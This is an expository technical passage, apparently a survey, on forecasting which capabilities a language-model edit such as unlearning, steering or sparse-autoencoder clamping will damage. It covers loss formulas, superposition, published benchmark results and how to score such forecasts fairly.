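# Using learned feature dictionaries to predict which capabilities a model edit will damage

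## Model edits, collateral damage and feature dictionaries

A model edit is any deliberate change to a trained language model's weights or activations. The weights are the numbers that training sets, and the activations are the vectors that the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) as it runs. Developers edit models to remove dangerous knowledge, correct a wrong fact or change how a model behaves. Edits often also weaken abilities that nobody meant to change, which researchers call collateral damage. They mostly find it afterwards, by testing the edited model. Newer work tries to predict it from "features", which are directions inside the model that interpretability tools extract and that often correspond to something a person can name.

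### Removing bioweapons knowledge, losing virology

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) compiled 4,157 multiple-choice questions on knowledge closely related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, then tried to remove the biological and cyber knowledge from three open models. This kind of edit is called unlearning, and the forget set is the collection of texts whose content it should remove. To check what else the models lost, they used MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of school, university and professional subjects. Guessing scores 25% on all of these tests.

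| Accuracy before → after, % | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (target) | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| Hazardous chemistry (not a target) | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
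| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Zephyr and Yi now do no better than chance on introductory virology, and all three models have lost about 20 points or more on computer security, although the bottom row alone shows almost no damage. Some of the virology loss was arguably intended, since the hazardous questions include a block on dual-use virology, but Li and colleagues count it as overshoot. Scores fell by up to five points on college biology and hardly changed on chemistry.

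An ordinary test can also miss damage altogether. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, applied the same unlearning method to a model, which still scored 56.4% on MMLU afterwards. When they put a question from the hazardous set before each MMLU question, accuracy fell to 29.4%. The edited model answered chlorophyll when asked which pigment makes plants green, but produced "This is a saaaa" when the question had a preface containing words such as "biosecurity". Distraction from the extra question can't explain the whole drop, because a model edited with their own, gentler method scored 43.0% on the same prompts.

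The simplest way for a developer to predict this damage before making an edit is to assume that material resembling the forget set will suffer most. Virology, for example, should suffer more than chemistry because it is more like bioweapons research. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods on questions at graded distances from hazardous biology. Accuracy fell most near the target and recovered with distance, though some methods did lasting damage at every distance. Resemblance is therefore a serious alternative to forecasting from the model's internals, which takes more work and is worthwhile only where it gets something right that resemblance gets wrong.

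### What each kind of edit changes

The bluntest form of unlearning is gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts the weights so that the model gives a text a higher probability, and gradient ascent runs the same procedure backwards on the forget set. As *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) writes it, the edit minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{GA} = \mathbb{E}\,[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)],$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the edited model gives to the forget-set response $y$ after the prompt $x$. This quantity has no floor. A probability can shrink towards zero for ever, its logarithm falls without limit, and each step can move the model's output by a constant amount. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) reports what follows in practice: the model's general usefulness quickly drops to zero.

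Negative preference optimization (NPO), the remedy that paper proposes, adds a brake. Let $r = \log(P_\theta / P_{ref})$ compare the probability of the forget-set response under the edited model with its probability under the original. The loss, in the form that *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) gives, simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L}_{NPO} = \tfrac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\,[\log(1 + e^{\beta r})],$$

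with $\beta$ a positive constant. Its slope in $r$ is $2e^{\beta r}/(1+e^{\beta r})$. At the start $r = 0$ and the slope is 1, exactly as in gradient ascent. As the response becomes less likely than it was, $r$ turns negative and the slope fades towards zero, so texts that the model has already lost stop driving the update. Neither loss restricts which weights may move.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the method behind the table above, works on activations in the middle of the model instead of on output probabilities. It trains the weights on two terms:

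$$\mathcal{L}_{forget} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert M_{new}(t) - c\,u \rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{retain} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert M_{new}(t) - M_{old}(t) \rVert^2.$$

Here $M(t)$ is the activation at one chosen layer for token $t$, $u$ is a fixed random direction, and $c$ sets how far to push. On forget-set tokens, the first term pushes activations towards $c\,u$, where later layers can make little use of them. The second term keeps activations on harmless text near their original values. Li and colleagues found that they needed to update only the chosen layer and the two before it. For the harmless text they used Wikitext, which consists of Wikipedia articles, because RMU worked better when that text was clearly different from the forget set. As a result, nothing in the training marked which biology to keep, which they give as the reason the model lost virology knowledge.

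Knowledge editing aims to change a single fact in a model, such as who holds an office. ROME, a well-known 2022 method, adds a rank-one matrix to the weights of one feed-forward layer so that the internal vector representing the subject retrieves the new answer instead of the old one. Even an edit this small affects more than the target fact, and some of these effects are welcome. For example, if an edit adds a son to a family with a daughter, the model should also identify her as his sister. Rinberg and colleagues trace the term "ripple effect" to work on such entailments and extend it to any unintended change in related knowledge.

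The remaining edits leave the weights alone and act while the model runs. Steering adds a vector to the activations,

$$h' = h + \alpha d,$$

where $h$ is the activation at some layer, $d$ a direction and $\alpha$ the strength of the push. Clamping fixes the strength of one feature at a chosen value, often only on the tokens where the feature is active; a clamp to zero is an ablation. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, clamped biology features to negative values, since ablation alone did next to nothing.

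### The sparse autoencoder

Clamping needs a list of features to choose from, and nowadays the list usually comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network that researchers train separately, on activations they have recorded from the model. In the notation of Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, it consists of two maps:

$$a = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,a + b_{dec}.$$

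The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of strengths $a$, one for each feature. The decoder turns this list into $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one feature's decoder direction, the vector that the feature adds when it is active, so $\hat{x}$ is a constant plus a weighted sum of these directions. The full set of directions is the feature dictionary.

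Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ and almost all the strengths to zero. Without the push to zero, a dictionary with more directions than dimensions could reproduce $x$ in infinitely many ways, none of them informative. One dictionary that Farrell and colleagues used has about 16,000 features, of which roughly 59 are active on an average token.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the main variants, which differ in the function $\sigma$. The ReLU version sets negative values to zero, and a penalty on the sum of the strengths pushes most of the remaining values to zero. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values for each token and zeroes the others, so the designer sets the sparsity directly. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and keeps a value only if it exceeds that threshold.

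An SAE learns its features without labels. A researcher or another language model labels a feature afterwards by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and describing what they have in common. For example, feature 9163 in Farrell and colleagues' dictionary for Gemma-2B counts as a biology feature because it responds most strongly to passages on evolution, natural selection, mutation and fitness.

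A pattern in a direction's top texts is weaker evidence than it looks, because those texts can be similar even if the model doesn't use the direction. Shi and colleagues recount a 2021 experiment on the language model BERT in which annotators found a pattern in the top texts for 80% of the model's own coordinates and 82% of random directions. The annotators found a pattern in only 14% of random sets of sentences, so they weren't simply seeing patterns everywhere.

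A correct label can also mislead someone editing a model, because it describes what activates a feature rather than what the feature does to the output. Arad and colleagues steered Gemma-2 with a feature that responds to the word "primary". Moderate steering had no visible effect, but strong steering made the model repeat "school", as it might after the word "primary". In their samples, features rarely both tracked the input closely and affected the output in a readable way.

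### Why an edit along one direction moves the others

The model's own neurons would be a simpler dictionary, but many of them are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Two dimensions allow only two perpendicular directions, for example, so a third feature must overlap with at least one of them. The overlap is tolerable when features are sparse, because features that are rarely active are rarely active at the same time.

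Polysemanticity and superposition are easy to confuse. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie at right angles and each has its own neuron, a 45-degree rotation makes both neurons respond to both features. The neurons are then polysemantic, but the features are not in superposition because they still don't overlap. Collateral damage depends on the overlap between feature directions, whether or not the neurons are polysemantic.

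A two-dimensional example shows how the damage arises. Three arrows of length 1, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, start at the same point and lie 120 degrees apart, and each represents a feature. The inner product of any two is $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. We read a feature from the state $h$ by taking the inner product of $h$ with the feature's arrow and replacing a negative result with zero.

Suppose a text activates only feature 2, at strength 1. Then $h = w_2$, the raw readings are $-\tfrac{1}{2}$, $1$ and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$, and zeroing the negatives gives the correct strengths of 0, 1 and 0. Three features can therefore fit into two dimensions without error as long as only one is active at a time. When all three are equally active, the arrows cancel and $h$ is the same as when no feature is active, so it is impossible to distinguish the two states from $h$. Elhage and colleagues found triangles like this,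 along with pentagons and other regular shapes, in small networks they trained on artificial data.

Now steer along $w_1$ with strength 1 on the same text. The state becomes $w_1 + w_2$. Feature 1 now reads $\tfrac{1}{2}$, and feature 2 has dropped from 1 to $\tfrac{1}{2}$. The edit was about feature 1 only, and it has halved feature 2. Pushing the other way, as negative clamping does, brings a different surprise. Take a state in which nothing is active and subtract $w_1$: the readings become $-1$, $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}$, so features 2 and 3 appear at half strength though no text evoked them. The general rule is one line of algebra:

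$$w_j \cdot (h + \alpha d) - w_j \cdot h = \alpha\,(w_j \cdot d).$$

The raw reading of feature $j$ changes by the strength of the push times the inner product of the push direction and the feature's direction, so it stays the same only when the two directions are at right angles.

Language models have thousands of dimensions, and the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so any single overlap can be tiny, but there are a great many overlaps. For $N$ directions of length 1 in $n$ dimensions, a bound from Shi and colleagues implies that a direction's squared inner products with all the others add up, on average, to at least $(N-n)/n$. With 16,384 features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, this is about 6.1. A push of size 1 along an average feature shifts the reading of every other feature by only about 0.02, but the squares of those shifts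 add up to about six times the square of the intended shift. Thresholds like those of JumpReLU remove most shifts of that size. Whether the remaining shifts matter depends on the later layers.

For those layers, Duan (2026) gives a first-order version of the same rule in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*. For a small push, the change in a later feature is roughly $\alpha$ times the inner product of $d$ with the direction to which that later feature is most sensitive. A feature whose decoder direction has many close neighbours, or which is often active together with many others, should therefore have wider effects. Duan offers this as motivation for experiments, not as a result, but it is practical because both properties can be computed before intervening on the model.

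### The shared-feature hypothesis

An edit can do damage through overlap between different features, but it does so more directly when two abilities share the same features. To measure this sharing, researchers can run the forget set and an evaluation set (the texts or questions later used to measure the damage) through the model and its SAE, and compare which features are active. Unlearning has to disturb the activations that the forget set evokes. If the evaluation set relies on the same features, the edit disturbs those too, and accuracy should fall roughly in line with how much the two sets share. On this account, virology accuracy collapsed because viruses, hosts and mutations activate much the same features in a textbook as in a weapons protocol.

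This is only a hypothesis, but it fits well with an observation that Rinberg and colleagues cite from earlier work. Models can rebuild a removed capability from fragments of harmless knowledge, so removing it completely would mean removing those fragments too. Some collateral damage would then be unavoidable, and the fragments would be the place to look for it.

This reasoning still has two weaknesses. First, a feature can be active on a text without contributing to the answer. Some features respond to punctuation or to the layout of a multiple-choice question, and nearly every pair of test sets shares those. Second, the edit may not act along features. Gradient ascent moves whichever weights lower its loss, and RMU pushes activations towards a random direction that has nothing to do with biology. Shared features could still matter in these cases by triggering the edit's effect. In Ling and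 colleagues' explanation of the chlorophyll failure, a harmless prompt activates features near the removed domain, and the edited layers then turn its activations into ones that later layers can't use.

Predictions based on shared features also need to be distinguished from predictions based on similar wording. Virology and bioweapons research share vocabulary and presumably features, so correctly predicting the virology loss favours neither explanation. Researchers can test between them using pairs of texts that look unrelated but activate the same features, and pairs that look alike but activate different ones.

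## Measuring damage and scoring a forecast

A forecast of collateral damage assigns a predicted loss to each subject or text. Scoring the forecast requires a measure of the actual loss and a rule for comparing it with the prediction. A poor choice of either can make a useless forecast look good.

### Accuracy by subject

The usual measure is the drop in accuracy on a benchmark. Researchers have to break it down by subject, because a collapse in one subject, like the one in virology, barely changes the overall MMLU score. Subject scores are noisy, though. For a model that gets half of 100 questions right, the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of five points. Testing the original and edited models on the same questions removes part of this noise, but a drop of two or three points may still be due to chance. Once virology accuracy is down to 25%, the level expected from guessing,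 a harsher edit can't lower it any further.

Gains can also offset losses. If an edit breaks ten answers in a subject and repairs ten others, the measured drop in accuracy is zero. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in compressed models, which are supposed to behave like the originals while using less memory. Accuracy often stayed about the same while individual answers "flipped", some from right to wrong and a similar number from wrong to right.

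### Knowledge holes

Multiple-choice tests also don't measure how well a model writes answers, which is most of what people ask it to do. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for the losses these tests miss. They define a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well, the unlearned model answers badly, and the forget set doesn't answer.

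They searched in two ways. For "adjacent" questions, a language model took keywords from the forget set and wrote harmless questions around them. For "latent" questions, they used reinforcement learning to train another model to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly, with a bonus for variety. They kept only the latent questions that received the top score for failure. A judge model then graded the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant gibberish or an unfinished reply.

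Three of the four unlearning methods, LLMU, GAKL and NPOGD, removed harmful content from Mistral-7B-Instruct. LLMU and GAKL are forms of gradient ascent with an added term to protect other text, and NPOGD combines NPO with ordinary training on text the model should retain. The fourth method, RMU, was tested using its published model, a version of Zephyr-7B with hazardous biology knowledge removed. The table includes MT-Bench, which grades open-ended conversation from 1 to 10.

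| Before → after | LLMU | GAKL | NPOGD | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent questions, mean grade | 7.3 → 3.5 | 7.3 → 2.3 | 7.3 → 3.7 | 7.8 → 4.5 |
| Adjacent questions graded 1, % | 0 → 38.5 | 0 → 75.2 | 0 → 31.7 | 0 → 45.7 |
| Latent questions graded 1, % | 0.3 → 89.4 | 0.6 → 89.4 | 1.0 → 82.3 | 0 → 98.7 |
| MT-Bench | 6.7 → 5.1 | 6.7 → 5.5 | 6.7 → 6.0 | 7.3 → 7.0 |
| MMLU, % | 53.5 → 51.2 | 53.5 → 51.6 | 53.5 → 53.6 | 58.5 → 57.4 |

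MMLU scores changed by at most 2.3 points. MT-Bench scores reflected the damage from LLMU and GAKL but fell by only 0.3 for RMU, even though the RMU model failed completely on nearly half of its 105 adjacent questions. When asked how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry, the RMU model produced disconnected fragments.

Ko and colleagues selected the latent questions for failure, so the 98.7% doesn't estimate how often a user would see the model fail. They wrote the adjacent questions without consulting the unlearned model, which makes 45.7% the fairer figure, at least for questions close to the forget set. The latent questions also show how far the damage can spread from the forgotten topics. The GAKL model broke down when asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, and the NPOGD model when asked how to catch a butterfly, although the forget set was about drugs, weapons and banned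 substances. RMU's latent questions stayed within virology and vaccines. A forecast from text similarity has a good chance of predicting damage like RMU's, but a poor chance of predicting the kind found in the GAKL and NPOGD models.

Some of the damage may be impossible to forecast. Ko and colleagues repeated LLMU with all the weights trainable, using three random seeds. The mean adjacent grade fell from 7.3 to 5.2, with a standard deviation of about 2, compared with 0.1 for the original model. Most of that spread presumably comes from the seed, whose effect can't be predicted from the texts or the features.

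Further training to repair the known holes brought the adjacent grade back above 7, but harmful answers returned on 10% or 90% of the forget-set prompts, depending on the training loss. A new search also found new holes. Ko and colleagues conclude that future work should predict, before the edit, which knowledge is at risk. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models*, a 2026 follow-up, reports preliminary evidence of similar holes in models that also take images as input.

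### Perplexity and changes in the output

Perplexity can be measured on any text, without test questions. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each token, so a perplexity of 10 corresponds to a choice among ten equally likely tokens. The damage measure is the perplexity after the edit divided by the perplexity before it. Unlike multiple-choice accuracy, this ratio does not level off at chance when damage is severe.

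The ratio is only loosely related to what the model can still answer. *PREUNLEARN* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) ran gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then measured perplexity on Wikipedia passages and accuracy on questions written from them.

| Text | Perplexity ratio | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | −9.3 |
| Same domain | 3.49 | −3.6 |
| Other domains | 2.31 | −2.9 |

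The order is the same in both columns, which is reassuring for a forecast that only ranks. But the sizes of the changes differ, since perplexity more than doubled on unrelated domains while accuracy there fell by less than three points. Su and colleagues also warn that answers can change even when perplexity holds steady.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output distribution instead of the probability of one text. If the original model gives token $v$ probability $p(v)$ and the edited model gives it $q(v)$, then

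$$D_{KL}(p \parallel q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

Dutta and colleagues found that KL divergence correlates well with the share of flipped answers. But it doesn't distinguish harm from improvement. Suppose a question has two possible answers and an edit moves their probabilities from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6. The divergence is 0.08 whether the edit broke a right answer or fixed a wrong one. A move from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.70 and 0.30 gives a larger divergence, 0.20, even though the model's preferred answer stays the same. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) cites a similar finding, that KL divergence tracks how much two models disagree but not the direction of the disagreement.

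### A retrained model as the reference

All these measures compare the edited model with the original, so they count every loss as damage, including losses that would also appear in a model that had never seen the forget set. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, therefore retrain a model from scratch without the forget set and count only the edited model's additional errors as damage.

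Their experiments use image classifiers, which take little compute to retrain. In one, they deleted half of the training pictures of couches. After gradient ascent, test accuracy was 2.5 points lower than the retrained model's across all 100 classes, but 18.6 points lower on couches. On the couch pictures they did not delete, the gap was 33.1 points.

Retraining a large language model for every candidate edit is far too expensive. The retrained model is also a better reference for a request to delete particular documents than for the removal of bioweapons knowledge. A model retrained without a few hundred papers could learn much the same things from the rest of its training data, and an edit that successfully removed that knowledge would then be scored as causing damage.

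### Movement of features

Duan measures changes in a model's features, which are a less direct measure of ability. The experiment adds one feature's decoder direction at the last token of a short Wikipedia passage, then counts how many of a fixed panel of features in a later layer change by more than 0.05. The main damage score divides that count by the size of the change in the logits, the raw scores from which the model computes token probabilities.

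This takes little compute and needs no test questions, but a feature can move without the model losing a skill. In GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, a push moved about 12 to 27 panel features on average, while the mean KL divergence of the next-token distribution was 0.007 or less. Duan lists the reliance on this proxy as a limitation. There is also some risk of circularity, because the forecast and the damage score come from two dictionaries of the same family. If the two share a flaw, the forecast could look more accurate than it is.

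### Separating location from strength

Stronger edits do more damage nearly everywhere. Across the eight unlearning methods that Rinberg and colleagues tested, those that removed more knowledge near the target also tended to remove more far from it. The pattern is even clearer within a single run, as Ko and colleagues found when they tested LLMU at three points in its training.

| Training step | Harmful answers on the forget set, % | Adjacent questions graded 1, % |
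|---|---|---|
| 400 | 54 | 0 |
| 600 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 740 | 0 | 38.5 |

The forget set and the adjacent questions are the same in all three rows, so their similarity in wording and the overlap of their features in the original model are the same too. A forecast based on either measure is therefore identical for step 600 and step 740. At best, it can predict which subjects a given edit will damage more than others.

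Researchers usually score such a ranking with Spearman's rank correlation. With $n$ cases and no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d$ is the difference between a case's predicted rank and its actual rank. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one −1, and an uninformative one about 0.

Pooling edits of different strengths can make this score misleading. Suppose we test a weak edit and a strong edit on the same four subjects, and the strong edit's smallest damage exceeds the weak edit's largest. A forecast correctly ranks the strong edit's four cases above the weak edit's, but reverses the order of subjects within each edit. Each edit contributes $9+1+1+9=20$ to the sum of squares, so $\rho = 1 - 240/504 = 0.52$. The correlation is respectable only because the forecast identifies the stronger edit, and it is wrong about which subjects each edit damages most.

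The cleanest remedy is to compute the correlation separately for each edit and then average the results. Another is to stop all the edits at the same level of forgetting. Dividing damage by the strength of the edit is more common. Duan divides by the change in the logits, and Su and colleagues divide the rise in log-perplexity on the evaluation set by the rise on the forget set. Division works only if damage grows in proportion to strength, and in the LLMU run it didn't. The first 50-point fall in harmful answers, between steps 400 and 600, came with almost no damage, and nearly all the damage came with the last four points.

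A predictor that seems to measure a property of features can also reflect the strength of the intervention. For example, a longer decoder direction makes the intervention stronger. In Llama-3.1-8B, Duan found a rank correlation of 0.73 between the length of a feature's decoder direction and the strength of the intervention.

### Precision and recall

A developer may want a list of subjects to check more than the full ranking. Scoring a list requires a threshold for damage, such as a drop of five points. Recall is then the share of damaged subjects that are on the list, and precision is the share of listed subjects that were damaged.

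In an invented example, an edit tested on eight subjects damages only virology, genetics and anatomy. One forecast lists all eight subjects as damaged, and another lists only virology, genetics and chemistry.

| Forecast | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All eight subjects | 3/3 = 1.0 | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| Virology, genetics, chemistry | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/3 = 0.67 |

The first forecast ranks highest on recall, with a perfect score, but it would have named the same eight subjects for any edit. A forecast can therefore identify every damaged subject without using any information about the edit. Precision alone is also misleading, because a forecast that named only virology would score 1.0 and miss two of the three damaged subjects. Plain accuracy doesn't solve the problem, since a forecast of no damage would be right about five of the eight subjects.

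The second forecast is better, but one edit is weak evidence for it, and a convincing result needs many. Picking three of the eight subjects at random would include at least two damaged ones in 16 of the 56 possible choices, or 29% of the time.

### Unseen domains and fragile subjects

Those edits also have to differ from the ones used to fit the forecast. If forget sets about the same topic appear in both training and testing, a forecaster can do well by memorizing the topic. To prevent this, Su and colleagues leave out one domain at a time, fit the forecaster on forget sets from the others, and test it on the domain left out. They also reserve another domain for a final test.

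Leaving out forget-set domains doesn't by itself deal with evaluation sets that break easily under any edit. Write the damage that edit $f$ does to evaluation set $e$ as

$$D_{fe} = m + s_f + v_e + i_{fe},$$

where $m$ is the average over all cases, $s_f$ the extra strength of the edit, $v_e$ the fragility of the evaluation set, and $i_{fe}$ whatever is left. Ranking within one edit removes $s_f$, but $v_e$ remains. A forecaster could score well by putting the same delicate subjects at the top every time, without using any relation between them and the forget set.

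Su and colleagues found this kind of fragility, with some evaluation domains more vulnerable than others to unlearning elsewhere. Rinberg and colleagues found small bumps at the same distances from the target in the accuracy curves of all eight methods, and attributed them to the questions. A simple control is to predict each evaluation set's damage from its average damage under the other edits. This prediction is useful to a developer, since a fragile subject deserves checking whatever the cause. But if a feature-based forecast is no more accurate than this control, the features have contributed nothing.

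### A fair test against text similarity

The most important comparison here is between forecasts based on features and forecasts based on text similarity. A fair comparison scores both on the same edits, the same evaluation sets and the same damage measure. Correlations from separate studies can't be compared fairly because the tests may differ in difficulty. Almost any forecast does well on a test that mixes subjects close to the forget set with unrelated ones, while a test confined to branches of biology is hard, so a correlation of 0.6 on the first may be a worse result than 0.4 on the second.

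Both forecasts should also use the same training edits for any fitting or threshold selection, and the text-based forecast should use a good embedding model, not just a count of shared words. Uncertainty should be estimated by resampling whole edits. Ten edits tested on 50 subjects give 500 pairs, but the pairs within an edit share its seed, strength and forget set, so they amount to far fewer than 500 independent trials.

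Because the two forecasts will often agree, a direct test of what features add is to fit one forecast on text similarity alone and another on text similarity plus feature overlap, then check whether the second predicts damage better on edits held out from fitting both.

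## The baseline forecast from text similarity

A forecast from text similarity uses only the texts themselves and a small embedding model that is separate from the model under edit. An embedding model turns a passage into a vector, and passages on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. Averaging the vectors of the forget set gives its centroid, $c_f$, and averaging those of an evaluation set gives $c_e$. The forecast is the cosine similarity between them,

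$$\cos(c_f, c_e) = \frac{c_f \cdot c_e}{\lVert c_f \rVert\,\lVert c_e \rVert},$$

and the evaluation set with the highest value should suffer most.

Suppose the embeddings have two dimensions and the forget set consists of two texts, at $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$. Its centroid is $(0.9, 0.3)$. If evaluation set A has its centroid at $(0.7, 0.7)$ and evaluation set B at $(-0.3, 0.9)$, their cosines with the forget centroid are 0.89 and 0, so the forecast is that A will lose more than B. The forecast ranks the losses but doesn't estimate their sizes. It takes seconds to compute and doesn't require access to the model's weights or activations.

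Averaging the embeddings of an evaluation set loses information. A set that is half virology and half contract law gets a middling forecast, even if half of it is at high risk of damage. Embeddings can also misjudge similarity. Rinberg and colleagues used embeddings to list the Wikipedia articles closest to each hazardous topic. For Agent Orange, the herbicide, the closest article was about an album of the same name. The article on related herbicides came third, and the top seven also included articles on blood oranges and the colour orange.

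### A test on 100 forget sets

Su and colleagues ran the most thorough test of forecasts from text. They cut the Wikipedia articles in WikiText-103 into passages, embedded them with the small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and grouped the embeddings into ten well-separated topics. From each topic they drew ten forget sets of 50 passages. They then unlearned each of the 100 sets separately from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL. UNDIAL trains a model to imitate its own outputs after lowering the scores of the tokens it should forget. For each model and algorithm, they measured all 100 edited models on 100 evaluation sets drawn from all ten topics.

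Damage fell with distance in all six combinations. Under gradient ascent on Llama, perplexity rose on average to 5.20 times its original value on the forget set, 3.80 times on other passages from the same topic and 2.42 times on the other topics.

What the forecaster has to predict is a damage ratio for each pair of forget set $f$ and evaluation set $e$:

$$\rho_{f,e} = \frac{\log P_e}{\log P_f},$$

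where $P_e$ is the evaluation set's perplexity after the edit divided by its perplexity before, and $P_f$ is the same ratio for the forget set. A value of 0 means the edit left the evaluation set alone, 1 means it hurt that set as much as the forget set, and anything above 1 means it hurt the wrong texts more. Putting the Llama averages into the formula gives $\log 3.80 / \log 5.20 = 0.81$ for the same topic and $\log 2.42 / \log 5.20 = 0.54$ for the others. On this scale gradient ascent did more than half as much harm to unrelated topics as to its target.

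The ratio becomes unstable when the edit is weak. NPO and UNDIAL raised perplexity on the forget set to between 1.05 and 1.65 times the original. At 1.05 the denominator is only 0.049, so a one per cent fluctuation in an evaluation set's perplexity moves $\rho$ by 0.2.

Su and colleagues describe each pair with about 80 numbers, computed from the texts and their embeddings without using the model's gradients or an edited model. Some describe only one of the two sets, such as the length of its passages, the variety of its vocabulary and how tightly its embeddings cluster. Others compare the sets, such as the cosine similarity of the centroids, the straight-line distance between them and the ratio of average passage lengths. The researchers then train three standard regression methods to predict $\rho$ from these numbers: ridge regression, which is linear, and random forests and XGBoost, which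 both combine many decision trees.

The leave-one-domain-out tests used nine topics, leaving out each in turn, and the final test used the tenth. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in $\rho$ that the forecast accounts for. The middle column gives the tenth-topic result for the regression method that did best in the leave-one-out tests, which is the result a developer would have got. The last column gives the result for the method that did best on the tenth topic, chosen with hindsight.

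| Model and algorithm | Leave-one-out, best method | Tenth topic, same method | Tenth topic, best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

These are good results for a method that doesn't use the model's internals. UNDIAL's damage is the most predictable by a wide margin. For gradient ascent, the forecast is much less accurate on the tenth and final topic, and for Qwen its accuracy there depends heavily on the regression method. XGBoost scored 0.87 in the leave-one-out tests but 0.26 on the final topic, where plain ridge regression still scored 0.75. Some of this is luck, because there is only one final topic.

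Two features of the design make the task easier than it would be in practice. The topics come from clustering the same embeddings that the forecaster uses and discarding passages that fit no cluster, so most pairs of topics are either clearly close or clearly far apart. A developer may need forecasts for the cases in between, such as whether removing bioweapons knowledge will hurt immunology more than anatomy. The tests also hold out topics only as forget sets, so a forecaster could still gain from knowing which evaluation sets are fragile.

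In a further experiment, Su and colleagues kept the trained forecasters fixed and raised the share of high-risk passages in the evaluation set. Predicted damage rose steadily, whereas randomly resampling the passages barely changed it. This shows that the forecasters respond to a real property of the evaluation texts, but the experiment can't distinguish fragility from closeness to the forget set, because either would produce that response.

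### How well the text features rank the damage

A developer mostly needs a forecast to rank the damage correctly. Su and colleagues also report rank correlations between predicted and measured damage. In the leave-one-out tests, the best regression method reached 0.93 for gradient ascent, 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL and at least 0.51 for NPO. The rankings were less accurate on the tenth topic, with the sharpest drop for NPO.

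A useful comparison for these numbers is a yes-or-no forecast based only on whether the two sets share a topic, as a tenth of the pairs in the full grid do. If damage were greater in all of those pairs than in any other, this forecast would score $\sqrt{3 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.52$. A correlation of 0.51, the lower limit for NPO, could thus come almost entirely from recognising shared topics. To reach 0.93, a forecast must also order the unrelated topics correctly, which is more useful but seems to be the task for which text similarity is least suited.

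In the ridge regression, distance between the centroids has by far the clearest effect, with damage shrinking as distance grows. Su and colleagues conclude that the relation between the two sets matters more than the properties of either. The typical length of the forget set's passages has the second clearest effect, with longer passages predicting more damage. Measuring length takes very little computation, so a forecast from the model's internals should have to outperform all the text features combined, not just centroid distance.

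Some of the coefficients are hard to interpret. For instance, a wider spread of word counts in the forget set lowers the predicted damage, while a wider spread of character counts raises it, even though the two measure almost the same thing. When near-duplicate variables get opposite signs, the regression is usually splitting one effect between them arbitrarily.

None of the 80 features comes from an SAE, so the experiment provides a baseline for feature overlap but doesn't test it. The experiment also leaves out RMU, which Su and colleagues name as a method whose damage might follow a different pattern because it works on activations. Rinberg and colleagues included RMU among their eight methods, and its damage was also largest near the target.

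### Why neighbours suffer

To explain why closeness correlates with damage, Dolgova and Stich derive the correlation for linear regression, a setting simple enough to solve exactly. The model predicts $y$ from a vector $x$ as $x \cdot \theta$, and gradient ascent on the squared error removes a single training point $(x_f, y_f)$.

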